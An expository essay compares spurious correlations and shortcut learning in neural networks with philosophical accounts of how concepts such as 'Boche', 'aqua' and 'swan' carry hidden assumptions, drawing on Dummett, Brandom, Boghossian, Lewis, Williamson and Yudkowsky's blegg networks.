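# Spurious correlations as hidden assumptions in the concepts that neural networks learn

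## Features, training data and spurious correlations

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that helps a system during training but fails or is irrelevant when people later use it. The standard example is a program that learns to recognise cows from photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass. These photographs give the program little basis for distinguishing cows from grass, so it may come to rely on the grass.

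Researchers mostly treat spurious correlations as a problem of accuracy, but we can also see them as a problem about concepts. A person who has met only white swans may call a bird a swan because of its long neck and outline, then conclude that it is white without checking. The assumption that swans are white has become part of how that person uses the concept. Similarly, if two properties always occurred together in a neural network's training data, the network could learn a single internal signal that the first property activates and that later steps of the computation use as if the second were also present. No single publication seems to make this whole comparison, whose parts come from philosophy and machine learning.

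### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A photograph enters as a list of pixel values. Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers from the list before it, and the last layer gives a score to every possible label. In supervised learning, developers assemble many inputs, attach to each the label they want, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels. The usual objective, empirical risk minimisation, is to make the average error over the $N$ training examples as small as possible:

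$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ is large when output and label disagree. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the average loss, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The formula does not distinguish the subject of a picture from its background. In their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the problem to the fact that, when background and label are strongly correlated, a network that relies on the background can lower the average error just as well as one that relies on the animal.

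The training distribution is the population of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the training examples come. Developers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This only measures how well the network performs on new examples of the same kind, because the test photographs share every regularity of the training photographs, including accidental ones. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs of cows on beaches.

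### Features, representations and probes

A feature is a property of an input that can be present or absent, such as grass in a photograph, a person's smile or code in a text. The literature often uses the word more loosely. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, apply it to any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several uses in which a feature is itself something inside the network, such as a single neuron or a component of a circuit, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The first, narrower sense suits this subject better because if "feature" meant both a property of the input and something inside the network, it would be hard even to ask whether two properties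 of photographs correspond to one thing or two inside the network.

The inner side is the representation, the pattern of activity that stands for a feature or concept and that later computation uses. The activity of a layer is a list of $d$ numbers, or a point in a $d$-dimensional space. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) sets out the common working assumption that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that a layer's activity is the sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present in the input. Under this assumption, a network that had merged cows with grass would have one direction for both instead of one for each. The assumption fits many features but not all. For example, Lee and colleagues report work in which language models represent the days of the week as a circle.

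To find out what a layer represents, researchers train a probe. As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes, they run inputs through the unchanged network, record the activity at some layer, and train a small classifier to predict a chosen property from that activity alone. If the classifier does well on fresh inputs, the layer carries information about the property. If it does badly, the layer may still carry the information under a different description from the one the researchers tried. This happened with a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. A simple probe for black and white stones was right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while a probe for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 per cent.

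A probe's high score can be misleading. Information can be present in a layer without affecting what the network does, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence. The probe can also learn spurious correlations, as the network can. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), probes often score highly while relying heavily on features that predict the target concept but aren't necessary to it. In the extreme case, if every photograph of a cow in the probe's training data shows grass and no other photograph does, a "cow probe" and a "grass probe" receive identical labels and are therefore the same probe.

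### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

The cow example comes from an illustration in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows the labels a commercial tagging service gave to three photographs of cows. For the cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one seaside photograph, the top five labels included no animal, and for another, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

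Three photographs are weak evidence, but the same paper also reports error rates for images of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at fixed sites in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on images from ten sites misidentified 19 per cent of animals in other images from those sites and 41 per cent at nine sites not used in training. Dependence on familiar scenery is one plausible reason for the difference, but probably not the only one. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, error rates fell at both old and new sites, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at old ones (20 per cent against 8). Lighting and camera angle also change from site to site.

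*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls failures of this sort "shortcut learning" and defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In its smallest example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are enough to solve the task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer distinguished stars from moons. People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over the other features.

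Later surveys, such as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), distinguish spurious correlations, which are facts about data, from shortcuts, which arise when a model bases its decisions on such correlations. The 2024 survey also distinguishes correlations that come from the world from those that come from sampling. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so that correlation comes from the world. If only the waterbird pictures in a collection happened to carry a photographer's signature, that correlation would come from the sampling. A larger and more careful sample can remove the correlation with the signature, but waterbirds will still appear near water more often than landbirds, however many photographs one collects.

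Researchers use the word "spurious" in different senses. Statisticians mean a correlation that is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 machine-learning papers and found a causal notion in only 12. The most common objection, in 44 per cent of the papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. In 36 per cent it was that the correlation is irrelevant to the task, and smaller shares objected that it is harmful or that a human would not use it (a paper could count more than once). Formal definitions still require judgement. *UNMASK* (2026) starts from pairs of a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ for which $P(y \mid a) \neq P(y)$, meaning that the attribute changes the probability of the label. For the label "cow", the animal's shape meets this condition as easily as the grass does, so the condition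 alone does not determine which is spurious. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

A spurious correlation can be defined as a co-occurrence in the training data that does not hold where the model is later used, or that is irrelevant to the intended task. This definition combines the two most common complaints about such correlations. A shortcut is then a decision rule that succeeds on the training data by using a feature other than the intended one. Both definitions have to refer to somebody's intention, because whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

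Neither definition limits how strong the correlation may be. Jiang and colleagues require that a spurious attribute appear with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues, responding to an earlier edition of that survey, argue that a perfect correlation can still be spurious. Perfect correlations matter most for the comparison with concepts because they leave the network no counterexample to learn from.

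### Two features and four cells

Two features, a cow and grass, can each be present or absent, which gives four kinds of photograph. Suppose the training data contain only cows on grass and camels on sand.

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | cow on grass: in training | cow on sand: never seen |
| **No cow** | camel on grass: never seen | camel on sand: in training |

The two empty cells represent the crossed cases, inputs in which one of two features that usually occur together is present without the other. The training data fix the answer in the other two cells, but the answer in each empty cell could be either "cow" or "not cow", so four rules fit the data perfectly. They answer "cow" whenever there is a cow, whenever there is grass, only when both are present, or whenever at least one is present.

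| Photograph | Follow the cow | Follow the grass | Require both | Accept either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | not cow | not cow | not cow | not cow |
| Cow on sand | cow | not cow | not cow | cow |
| Camel on grass | not cow | cow | not cow | cow |

The top two rows are identical across all the rules, so more data of that kind cannot tell the rules apart. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the same cows and camels to explain underspecified data. It describes two classifiers that are both perfect in training, one using the animal and the other the background, and notes that the correct label for a single cow in the desert would decide between them. One picture is not enough to decide among all four rules. If a desert cow is labeled "cow", both "follow the cow" and "accept either" still fit the data, and a labeled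 camel on grass is needed to separate them.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, use the grid as an experimental method. They train networks on diagonal data, in which several features always vary together, and then score each network on every cell, taking one feature at a time as the right answer. A network that responds only to whether there is a cow scores 100 per cent when the animal determines the right answer and 50 per cent when the background does. They find that networks favour some features over others quite consistently. By the table above, a network that requires both features and one that accepts either both score 75 per cent, whichever feature is taken as the right answer, so telling them apart requires looking at the two crossed cells separately.

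A spurious correlation sometimes fails in the cases that matter. Lee, Yao and Finn cite a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier that learns to detect the drain does well on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed but badly on untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

The table describes only a network's outputs. Two networks whose answers both depend on the grass may differ internally. One may represent cows and grass separately and base its answer on the grass alone, while the other may have a single representation that covers both. The second network contains a bundle, meaning two or more distinct features that co-occurred in training and that a learned concept treats as one. Geirhos and colleagues mention an image-labelling network that described a green, hilly landscape with no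 animal in it as a "herd of grazing sheep". A bundle of hills and sheep could explain this output, but so could a shortcut from hills to the word "sheep", and only examining the network's internals could distinguish the two.

Checking the crossed cells also requires somebody to have thought of the features first. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, recommends the same test as Scimeca and colleagues and notes that it needs a separate set of labels for each candidate cue. Those labels exist for cows and grass because the example is famous. Nobody creates labels for an assumption they haven't noticed, and in a person's thinking too, the harmful assumptions tend to be the ones the person never examined. This raises two questions. The first is whether a concept that a network learns from such data is really like a human concept that contains a false assumption, or only behaves like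 one. The second is whether anyone can find the assumption before a crossed case appears and the concept fails.

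## How a concept can contain an assumption

The white swan example fits a model of language that the philosopher Michael Dummett set out in a 1973 book on the logician Gottlob Frege. In this model, a word has grounds, the conditions under which speakers apply it, and consequences, what speakers infer or do once they have applied it. The philosopher Robert Brandom later built a theory of meaning, inferentialism, on this model. In Brandom's theory, anyone who uses a concept is committed to the inference from its grounds to its consequences, even if they have never put that inference into words.

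A concept's presupposition is the assumption that whatever meets its grounds also has its consequences. For someone who has seen only white swans, the presupposition is that every bird with a swan's neck and outline is white. A black swan is a crossed case because it meets the grounds but lacks one of the consequences.

Brandom intends the model to cover more than words that people apply by reasoning. As Marabini explains in *Brandom's inferentialist Theory and the Meaning Entitlement Connection*, the grounds for applying "red" usually come from looking, and the consequences of "ought" include actions. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things, but Brandom denies that it has the concept, since it cannot conclude that the thing is not green. Having a concept in his sense therefore requires that something further follow from a reliable response to a feature.

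### Why a critic has to refuse the word "Boche"

Dummett's best-known example is "Boche", an old insult for Germans. He gave its ground as German nationality and its consequence as being barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans. Later writers usually shorten this to two rules:

$$x \text{ is German} \;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ is Boche} \qquad\qquad x \text{ is Boche} \;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ is cruel}$$

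Logicians call the rule on the left an introduction rule because it leads from existing vocabulary to the new word. They call the rule on the right an elimination rule because it leads from the new word back to existing vocabulary. A speaker who follows both rules can infer "Klaus is cruel" from "Klaus is German", even though neither sentence contains the word "Boche".

McCullagh (2011), in *How to Use a Concept You Reject*, quotes Brandom's argument that a critic of the concept "Boche" cannot object to it by using the word. Saying that there are no Boche would imply that there are no Germans, because under the introduction rule every German is a Boche. Saying that there are Boche but that they aren't cruel would be a contradiction, because under the elimination rule every Boche is cruel. The critic can only decline to use the word and object in other terms, by saying that being German does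 not make a person cruel.

A false belief is easier to challenge when someone states it than when a concept contains it. If someone says that all Germans are cruel, a listener can deny it. But speakers can argue at length about who is Boche without ever discussing whether Germans are cruel. To raise that question, somebody needs separate words for the ground (being German) and the consequence (being cruel).

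### Conservative extension, and Brandom's defence of "temperature"

Dummett thought that the fault in "Boche" was a lack of harmony between its grounds and its consequences, and he connected harmony with a test from logic. Start with a language $L$ and add a new word with its rules to get a larger language $L^{+}$. The addition is a conservative extension if it allows no new inferences among the old sentences. In symbols, for any premises $\Gamma$ and conclusion $\varphi$ that belong to $L$,

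$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash_{L^{+}} \varphi, \text{ then } \Gamma \vdash_{L} \varphi$$

where $\vdash$ means that the rules of the language lead from the premises to the conclusion. "Boche" fails this test. Before the word arrived, no rule led from "Klaus is German" to "Klaus is cruel", and afterwards one does.

The most extreme failure is "tonk", a connective that the logician Arthur Prior invented in 1960. Its introduction rule lets us infer "$A$ tonk $B$" from any sentence $A$, and its elimination rule lets us infer $B$ from "$A$ tonk $B$". With both rules, we can infer "the moon is cheese", or any other sentence, from "snow is white". Nobody could reason this way, whereas people did use "Boche" and understood each other.

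Brandom accepts that "Boche" is not a conservative extension but denies that this is its flaw. His counterexample is "temperature", which isn't conservative either but is useful in physics. Scientists apply the word on many grounds, such as the height of a mercury column, the pressure of a gas in a sealed vessel or the electrical resistance of a wire. They also draw many consequences from it, such as that wax will melt or that heat will flow from one body into another. Whenever they accept a new kind of thermometer, they add a ground, which allows new inferences between things they could already describe. For example, once they accept resistance thermometers, they can use the resistance of a wire to predict whether wax will melt.

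For Brandom, the question is therefore whether people ought to endorse the inference. He describes the inference in "Boche" as "a commitment we cannot become entitled to", in a passage that Boghossian quotes in *Blind Reasoning* (Boghossian and Williamson, 2003). Dummett's test is still useful in this account, but it shows less than he thought. If a concept fails the test, it contains an assumption that the older vocabulary did not. People have to investigate Germans or thermometers to find out whether the assumption is a good one.

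The assumption can also have exceptions. Marabini stresses that, for Brandom, everyday inferences hold by default and can fail when somebody adds a premise. If I strike this dry match, it will light, but not if I strike it in a strong electromagnetic field. It will light in that field if it is inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that keeps the field out), but not if there is also no oxygen in the room. The original inference is still a good one despite these exceptions. Somebody's concept of a swan could similarly contain "normally white", and a single black swan would count against that much less than against "always white". Allowing exceptions doesn't justify the concept "Boche", because being German is no reason to expect cruelty even by default.

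### True assumptions that still make a concept defective

Boghossian argues that a concept can be defective even if its assumption is true, unlike the bad concepts discussed so far, whose assumptions were false or unsupported. He starts from a puzzle about logic. People reason from "$p$" and "if $p$, then $q$" to "$q$" (modus ponens) without being able to justify the rule, and they don't seem to be at fault. One explanation is that nobody can have the concept "if" without reasoning this way, so nobody could have checked the rule before adopting it. But if every inference that belongs to a concept came with a right to draw it, "Boche" would give xenophobes a right to their conclusion, so Boghossian needs a way to tell the acceptable concepts from the others.

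The rules for using a concept can lead to a true conclusion without justifying it. Suppose a theorist believes that water is made of some other stuff, which is itself made of H<sub>2</sub>O. The theorist calls this stuff "aqua" and stipulates that whatever is water is aqua and whatever is aqua is H<sub>2</sub>O. These rules allow the theorist to infer "this is H<sub>2</sub>O" from "this is water". The conclusion is true, but nobody can learn the chemical composition of water by making up a word.

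The word "flurg" works in the same way in mathematics. One rule for using it is that every elliptic curve (a kind of equation) is flurg, and the other is that anything flurg corresponds to a modular form (a highly symmetrical kind of function). Together, these rules amount to the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by proving a large part of this conjecture. The whole conjecture is now a theorem, so the rules for "flurg" never lead from a truth to a falsehood. But someone who adopted the word in 1960 would have reached a true conclusion without justification.

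Boghossian argues that such concepts rule out reasonable questions. Under the existing rules for "aqua", only someone who accepts the theory of aqua can have the concept, so a doubter cannot ask whether there is any. Even a theorist who feels certain should want a concept that allows for being wrong and lets other people disagree. "Neutrino" is such a concept. A physicist could understand the word and deny that there are neutrinos, because having the concept requires only a view about what neutrinos would be if they existed. Boghossian recommends making other concepts conditional in this way wherever possible.

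### Splitting a theory into a claim and a definition

The method for doing so comes from Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap, and Lewis (1970), *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, states it most clearly. For example, eighteenth-century chemists used the theory of phlogiston to explain fire. In a simplified version, phlogiston is a substance that all combustible bodies contain and lose when they burn. We can write this theory as $T[\text{phlogiston}]$, where "phlogiston" is the only word that people didn't already understand.

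Now replace the new word with a variable. The result, $T[x]$, is a description that something may or may not satisfy: "$x$ is a substance which all combustible bodies contain and lose when they burn". From this description one can build two sentences. The Ramsey sentence is the claim that something satisfies it:

$$\exists x\, T[x]$$

The Carnap sentence is a conditional. If something satisfies the description, then phlogiston does:

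$$\exists x\, T[x] \;\rightarrow\; T[\text{phlogiston}]$$

Together, the Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence are logically equivalent to the original theory. Anyone who accepts both can derive $T[\text{phlogiston}]$ by modus ponens. In the other direction, $T[\text{phlogiston}]$ implies the Ramsey sentence, because if phlogiston satisfies the description then something does. It also implies the Carnap sentence, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is true.

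The split is useful because the two sentences do different jobs. Lewis points out that the Ramsey sentence has exactly the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the whole theory, while the Carnap sentence has none except truths of logic. This is because, whatever the world is like, one can always choose something for "phlogiston" to stand for that makes the Carnap sentence true. If any substance fits the description, choose that one, and if none fits, the sentence's condition is false and any choice will do. In Dummett's terms, the Carnap sentence is a conservative extension. Only the Ramsey sentence can therefore be wrong about fire. Modern chemists reject it but can still accept the Carnap sentence, which is why they understand the word "phlogiston" while denying that the substance exists.

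Boghossian's proposal is that having a concept should require only the Carnap sentence. Marabini writes out what this means for "Boche". The Ramsey sentence becomes the claim that there is some property $F$ which every German has and which only cruel people have:

$$\exists F\,\big[\forall x(\text{German}(x) \rightarrow F(x)) \;\wedge\; \forall x(F(x) \rightarrow \text{cruel}(x))\big]$$

This Ramsey sentence is equivalent to the claim that all Germans are cruel. If there is such a property, every German has it and is therefore cruel. Conversely, if all Germans are cruel, then being German is such a property. For any concept with one ground and one consequence, the Ramsey sentence likewise reduces to the claim that everything with the ground has the consequence. That claim is the concept's presupposition, stated in words that anyone can dispute.

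If nothing satisfies a word's description, Carnap's conditional leaves open what the word names, but Lewis thinks it names nothing, as with phlogiston. If several things satisfy the description, he also prefers to say that the word names nothing, since any choice among them would be arbitrary. By that standard, the two rules for "Boche" would be too weak even if they were true, because being German, being cruel and various properties in between would all fit. Lewis does allow that a word may name something that comes close enough to satisfying the theory. This helps with concepts such as mass, which physicists kept after relativity overturned some of the Newtonian assumptions about it.

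The method can only split a theory that someone has written down, so an inference that people draw without noticing won't appear in the Ramsey sentence. Boghossian adds that some concepts have no conditional version. To accept a Carnap sentence, a person must already understand "if" and "there is", and so cannot hold those concepts conditionally. Basic logical concepts must therefore have their inferences built in, which he thinks is why nobody is to blame for using modus ponens without a justification. He admits that he has no complete account of which other concepts also lack a conditional version.

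### Williamson's objection

Timothy Williamson, in his half of the symposium, argues that having a concept does not require accepting particular inferences. A speaker with unorthodox opinions can reject them and still have the concept, because understanding a word for it is enough. He uses this argument against inferentialist accounts of logical words, theoretical terms and "Boche", including accounts that use the Ramsey–Carnap–Lewis method. For "Boche", he offers himself and Boghossian as counterexamples. Both understand what xenophobes mean by the word, which is why they find it offensive, but neither would infer that a German is cruel.

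McCullagh argues that some people possess the concept "Boche" but reject the rules for it. Some people who reject the rules still understand statements that contain the word. Anyone who understands such a statement can have thoughts that involve the concept, such as the thought that John thinks Klaus is a Boche. Philosophers normally use "possessing a concept" to mean being able to have such thoughts.

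Brandom can reply that his theory is about what speakers commit themselves to, and people often fail to draw inferences to which they are committed. That accounts for careless speakers but not for Williamson, who has made no such commitment. In the abstract of a talk on Williamson's argument, François Recanati challenges a different step by denying that understanding a word is enough for having the corresponding concept.

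McCullagh accepts the argument and narrows the claim it refutes. Calling Klaus a Boche uses the concept directly, while reporting that John thinks Klaus is a Boche only specifies what John thinks. The rules for "Boche" cover direct uses, but Williamson's examples are all reports. Inferentialists can therefore keep the claim that nobody can think of Klaus as a Boche without accepting the rules, and give up the stronger claim that nobody can have any thought involving the concept without accepting them. Someone who rejects the rules may still need to know them to see that if John thinks Klaus is a Boche, John also thinks Klaus is cruel.

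Williamson has doubts about this kind of knowledge too. In a later paper, he imagines a person who grows up in a narrow-minded community where "Boche" is the only word for Germans. This person has no word for the ground and so doesn't grasp any rule that leads from the ground to the insult, yet seems to understand "Boche" as well as any other xenophobe. Ramírez (2012), in *'Boghossian's Blind Reasoning', Conditionalization, and Thick Concepts*, answers that the person must have learned to pick out the right people by some signs before learning that there was supposed to be something wrong with them. She concludes that the ground and the insult are separable even for speakers who have no name for one of them. If she is right, a concept can have a separate ground and consequence even when its user has no words to distinguish them.

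On Williamson's rival account, cruelty is not part of the literal meaning of "Boche". Williamson (2003), in *Inference, Reference and the Semantics of Pejoratives*, follows Frege in separating a word's sense, which determines whether a sentence is true, from its tone. "Boche" would then have the same sense as "German", and the contempt would belong to its tone. "Klaus is a Boche" would be true if Klaus is German, but decent people would avoid saying it because of what they would convey. Whiting (2008), in *Conservatives and racists*, gives inferentialists a similar option. He rejects the two usual rules because they are not conservative, and according to McCullagh he lets "Boche" share the inferences of "German". In *Inferentialism, Representationalism and Derogatory Words*, Whiting adds a separate account of the word's emotional charge. McCullagh thinks that changing the rules in this way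 is ad hoc and gives up the example that made inferentialism attractive.

Neither side has clearly won the dispute. Rattan and Wikforss, in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, hold that Williamson's arguments defeat only the most demanding theories of understanding. *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* concedes that competence with a word doesn't require accepting any particular sentence, but resists Williamson's further conclusion that belief places no limits on understanding.

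Insults are an awkward test for a theory about assumptions, because much of what is wrong with them isn't an inference. Muehlebach (2021) argues that pointing out the bad inference behind a derogatory term often misses the point of using it. McCullagh notes, however, that the structure of the example doesn't depend on abuse. If the word's rules led from being German to being ambidextrous, a critic would understand the word just as well and have the same reasons to refuse it. The "aqua" and white swan examples don't involve insults either.

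Williamson's objection concerns what it takes to have a concept. It doesn't affect the weaker point that people who apply a concept on one ground and then draw a conclusion are relying on a link between the ground and the conclusion. The definition of a concept's presupposition needs only this weaker point, because the definition concerns how somebody uses the concept. Two people can therefore share a word, and perhaps a concept, while only one of them makes the assumption. An Australian who grew up with black swans and a European who has never seen one may both say "swan" and pick out mostly the same birds, but only the European is likely to assume that swans are white.

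### Presuppositions of sentences, and thick concepts

Philosophers of language usually mean something different by "presupposition". P. F. Strawson argued in 1950 that a person who says "The king of France is wise" presupposes that France has a king. Because France has no king, Strawson thought, the question of whether the statement is true or false doesn't arise. Such presuppositions survive negation, so a person who says "The king of France is not wise" still seems to presuppose that France has a king.

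The fault in Strawson's example is in the sentence rather than its concepts. Anyone can use the same concepts to say truly that France has no king, and the concept of a king doesn't license an inference from one property to another that kings may lack. "Boche" assumes a general link between two properties, and anyone who applies the word to a person relies on that assumption. The two kinds of presupposition can look alike, since "Klaus is not a Boche" also leaves the prejudice unchallenged. But finding out who rules France is enough to resolve the problem with Strawson's sentence, while a critic of "Boche" has to analyze the word itself.

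Thick ethical concepts, such as "courageous", "rude" and "cruel", join a description to an evaluation. Calling somebody courageous describes how that person faces danger and also praises it. Ramírez roughly treats the description as the ground for applying the word and the praise as a consequence of applying it. John McDowell argued that this can't work in general, because a person who didn't share the evaluation couldn't tell which new cases the word applies to. The acts that people call courageous may have nothing in common apart from what makes them admirable. Ramírez replies that the conditions for applying the word need not be physical. "German" doesn't stand for a natural kind either, and people can still check whether somebody is German before drawing any conclusion about the person's character.

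If McDowell is right, a thick concept has no ground separate from its evaluation, so no crossed case can meet the ground without deserving the evaluation. Even if Ramírez is right, people would disagree about the praise or blame in a crossed case, and no measurement would settle the disagreement. By contrast, someone can check a swan's color by looking at its feathers. The assumption in "Boche" is partly descriptive and partly evaluative, because its consequence, "cruel", is itself a thick concept. It includes a claim about how Germans behave, which evidence can test, but it also condemns them.

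### Whether any concept is purely descriptive

A purely descriptive concept would be one whose consequences never go beyond its grounds. "Vixen" looks like an example. People may apply it to anything that is a fox and female, and may then infer that the animal is a fox and female. Adding the word to a language that already has "fox" and "female" is a conservative extension, and there are no crossed cases.

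But this holds only relative to the older words. People recognise a fox by its coat and muzzle, and infer that it is a mammal, that it has lungs and that its young will be foxes. None of this follows from the coat and muzzle. The same is true of simpler words like "red". A person who sees that a ball is red usually infers that it will look red tomorrow and that other people will see it as red too. If someone removed every such inference, what remained would be close to the parrot's squawk, and Brandom would no longer count it as a concept.

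Boghossian's conditional concepts avoid claims about what exists, but people can form them only by using concepts that are not conditional. Williamson would say that if no particular inference is necessary for having a concept, then all the assumptions belong to the beliefs of the people who use it, and the concept itself could be free of them. Those assumptions would still mislead someone who met a black swan.

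Some concepts are purely descriptive relative to a given vocabulary, but on Brandom's account none is purely descriptive in an absolute sense. To find what a concept assumes, one has to decide which of the properties it combines to treat as separate, and be able to describe each without the other. This is easy for "swan", because everybody has words for shape and colour. Even someone who has met only white swans has these words, but has never had a reason to separate shape from colour when describing a swan.

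## What a network's concept can be said to assume

The comparison between a person's concept of a swan and a signal inside a neural network rests on a three-premise argument. Its terms come from philosophy and its facts from machine learning, but the argument is a reconstruction.

1. An internal signal has grounds, the inputs that trigger it, and consequences, what later layers and the network's behaviour do when it is active.
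2. Training shapes the link between the grounds and the consequences only through its results on the training data.
3. Some consequences succeed only if the input has a further property, which the grounds do not guarantee and which no part of the network checks.

The network's use of the signal therefore relies on a co-occurrence that held in the training data and may not hold elsewhere. This reliance corresponds to the assumption that swans are white. The argument does not settle whether the network understands anything or has concepts in Brandom's sense, because the definition of a presupposition concerns only how a concept works in use.

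### A network with a category at its centre

*Neural Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay about how people sort things into kinds, describes an imaginary factory where workers sort objects from a conveyor belt. A typical "blegg" is blue, egg-shaped and furry, glows in the dark and contains vanadium. A typical "rube" is red, cube-shaped and smooth, does not glow and contains palladium. Yudkowsky sketches two networks that predict an object's unobserved properties from its observed ones. Both have a node for each of the five properties, with positive values for the blegg-like version and negative values for the rube-like one.

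One network connects every node directly to every other. It learns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two nodes that are often active together. After training on enough bleggs, each property activates the others, so "blue" activates "furry" and "egg-shaped" activates "vanadium". The other network has an extra node in the middle, which stands for the category. Observed properties activate this central node, which then activates the nodes for properties not yet observed. This design needs five connections instead of ten for five properties, and 100 instead of 4,950 for a hundred properties.

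In the second design, every inference from one property to another passes through the hub. A simplified version with invented weights shows what this does. Let $c$, $s$ and $t$ be an object's colour, shape and texture, each between $-1$ and $+1$, and let the hub take their average:

$$h = \frac{c + s + t}{3}$$

The network then predicts both luminance and interior from $h$ alone. Yudkowsky's example is a furry, egg-shaped object that is reddish purple, which he models as a colour value of $-2/3$. The hub's value is $(-2/3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4/9$. This is positive, so the network predicts that the object will glow and contain vanadium, although nobody has tested either.

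Suppose that red objects never glow. The fully connected network can store this as a strong negative connection from colour to luminance and still predict vanadium from the object's texture. In the hub network, colour can affect the prediction about glowing only by changing $h$, which also changes the prediction about vanadium. Both predictions depend only on the value of $h$, not on which properties produced it. "Boche" works in the same way, since a speaker who has applied the word no longer needs to think about what led them to it.

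If sea-blue colour and a spheroid shape each indicated vanadium when found alone but palladium when found together, neither the fully connected network nor the hub network could easily represent this without extra nodes. Yudkowsky concludes that both networks "embody implicit assumptions about what kind of environmental structure is likely to exist". This is close to the comparison with concepts, but he is describing how a network's wiring limits what it can learn from any data, whereas the presupposition in the argument above comes from the data. In a factory where blue eggs contained palladium, the same hub network would learn to predict palladium.

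Yudkowsky drew these networks by hand to illustrate human thinking, and one reader commented under the essay that its background assumptions about brains and networks are dated. The example shows how an inference would pass through a hub if a network had one. Only experiments can show whether networks form such hubs in training.

### How often the assumption fails

To measure a presupposition, somebody has to specify when the signal counts as active, how later computation or behaviour uses it, and what property that use requires. The assumption's failure rate is then the share of inputs that trigger the signal but lack the required property. For a signal $s$, a required property $q$ and a population of inputs $D$,

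$$F_D(s,q) \;=\; P_{x \sim D}\big(x \text{ lacks } q \;\big|\; x \text{ triggers } s\big)$$

In the factory, the signal is the hub's activity, its use is to send objects to the vanadium bin, and the required property is vanadium. In a companion essay, *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008), Yudkowsky supposes that about 2 per cent of blue eggs contain palladium instead. If the hub is active for all blue eggs and nothing else, the failure rate for sorting is about 2 per cent. But the palladium eggs are just as likely to glow as other blue eggs, so they don't matter to somebody who uses the signal to predict glowing. The failure rate therefore depends on both the signal and its use. Yudkowsky similarly notes that the question "Is it a blegg?" sometimes stands in for "Which bin does it go in?" and sometimes for "Will it glow in the dark?"

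The following counts are invented. They compare the factory's training data with the objects that arrive after it changes its supplier.

| | Training | New supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Objects that trigger the signal | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Of these, objects without vanadium | 100 | 1,400 |
| **Failure rate for sorting** | **2%** | **35%** |
| Of these, objects that do not glow | 50 | 40 |
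| **Failure rate for predicting glow** | **1%** | **1%** |

The network is the same in both columns. Its assumption about vanadium has become much worse because the world has changed, while its assumption about glowing is as good as before.

When the signal is a classifier's final output, statisticians call this quantity the false discovery rate. It differs from the overall error rate because it ignores objects that contain vanadium but don't trigger the signal. The factory loses metal on those objects, but they don't violate the assumption, which is only that objects that trigger the signal contain vanadium.

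If the required property becomes rarer, the failure rate can rise and a safe assumption can become unsafe, even if the signal responds to each kind of object exactly as before. Suppose that half the training objects contain vanadium, and that the signal is active for 98 per cent of these and 2 per cent of the others, which gives the 4,900 correct cases and 100 failures in the training column. If only 1,000 objects in 10,000 contain vanadium, the signal is active for 980 of them and for 180 of the other 9,000. The failure rate rises from 2 per cent to $180/1{,}160$, or about 16 per cent.

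The counts also show that training may do little to correct an assumption. With a failure rate of 2 per cent, 100 training examples contradict the link between the signal and vanadium, so a network could lower its average loss slightly by finding a mark that distinguishes the odd eggs. With a failure rate of zero, checking for the required property would not lower the training loss at all.

### Evidence that a network uses a signal

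A signal that nothing uses has no consequences, so it has no presuppositions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes four things that researchers may mean when they say that an internal state represents something. The state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages could use, and later stages may actually use it. The comparison with concepts requires the last of these, which a successful probe does not establish.

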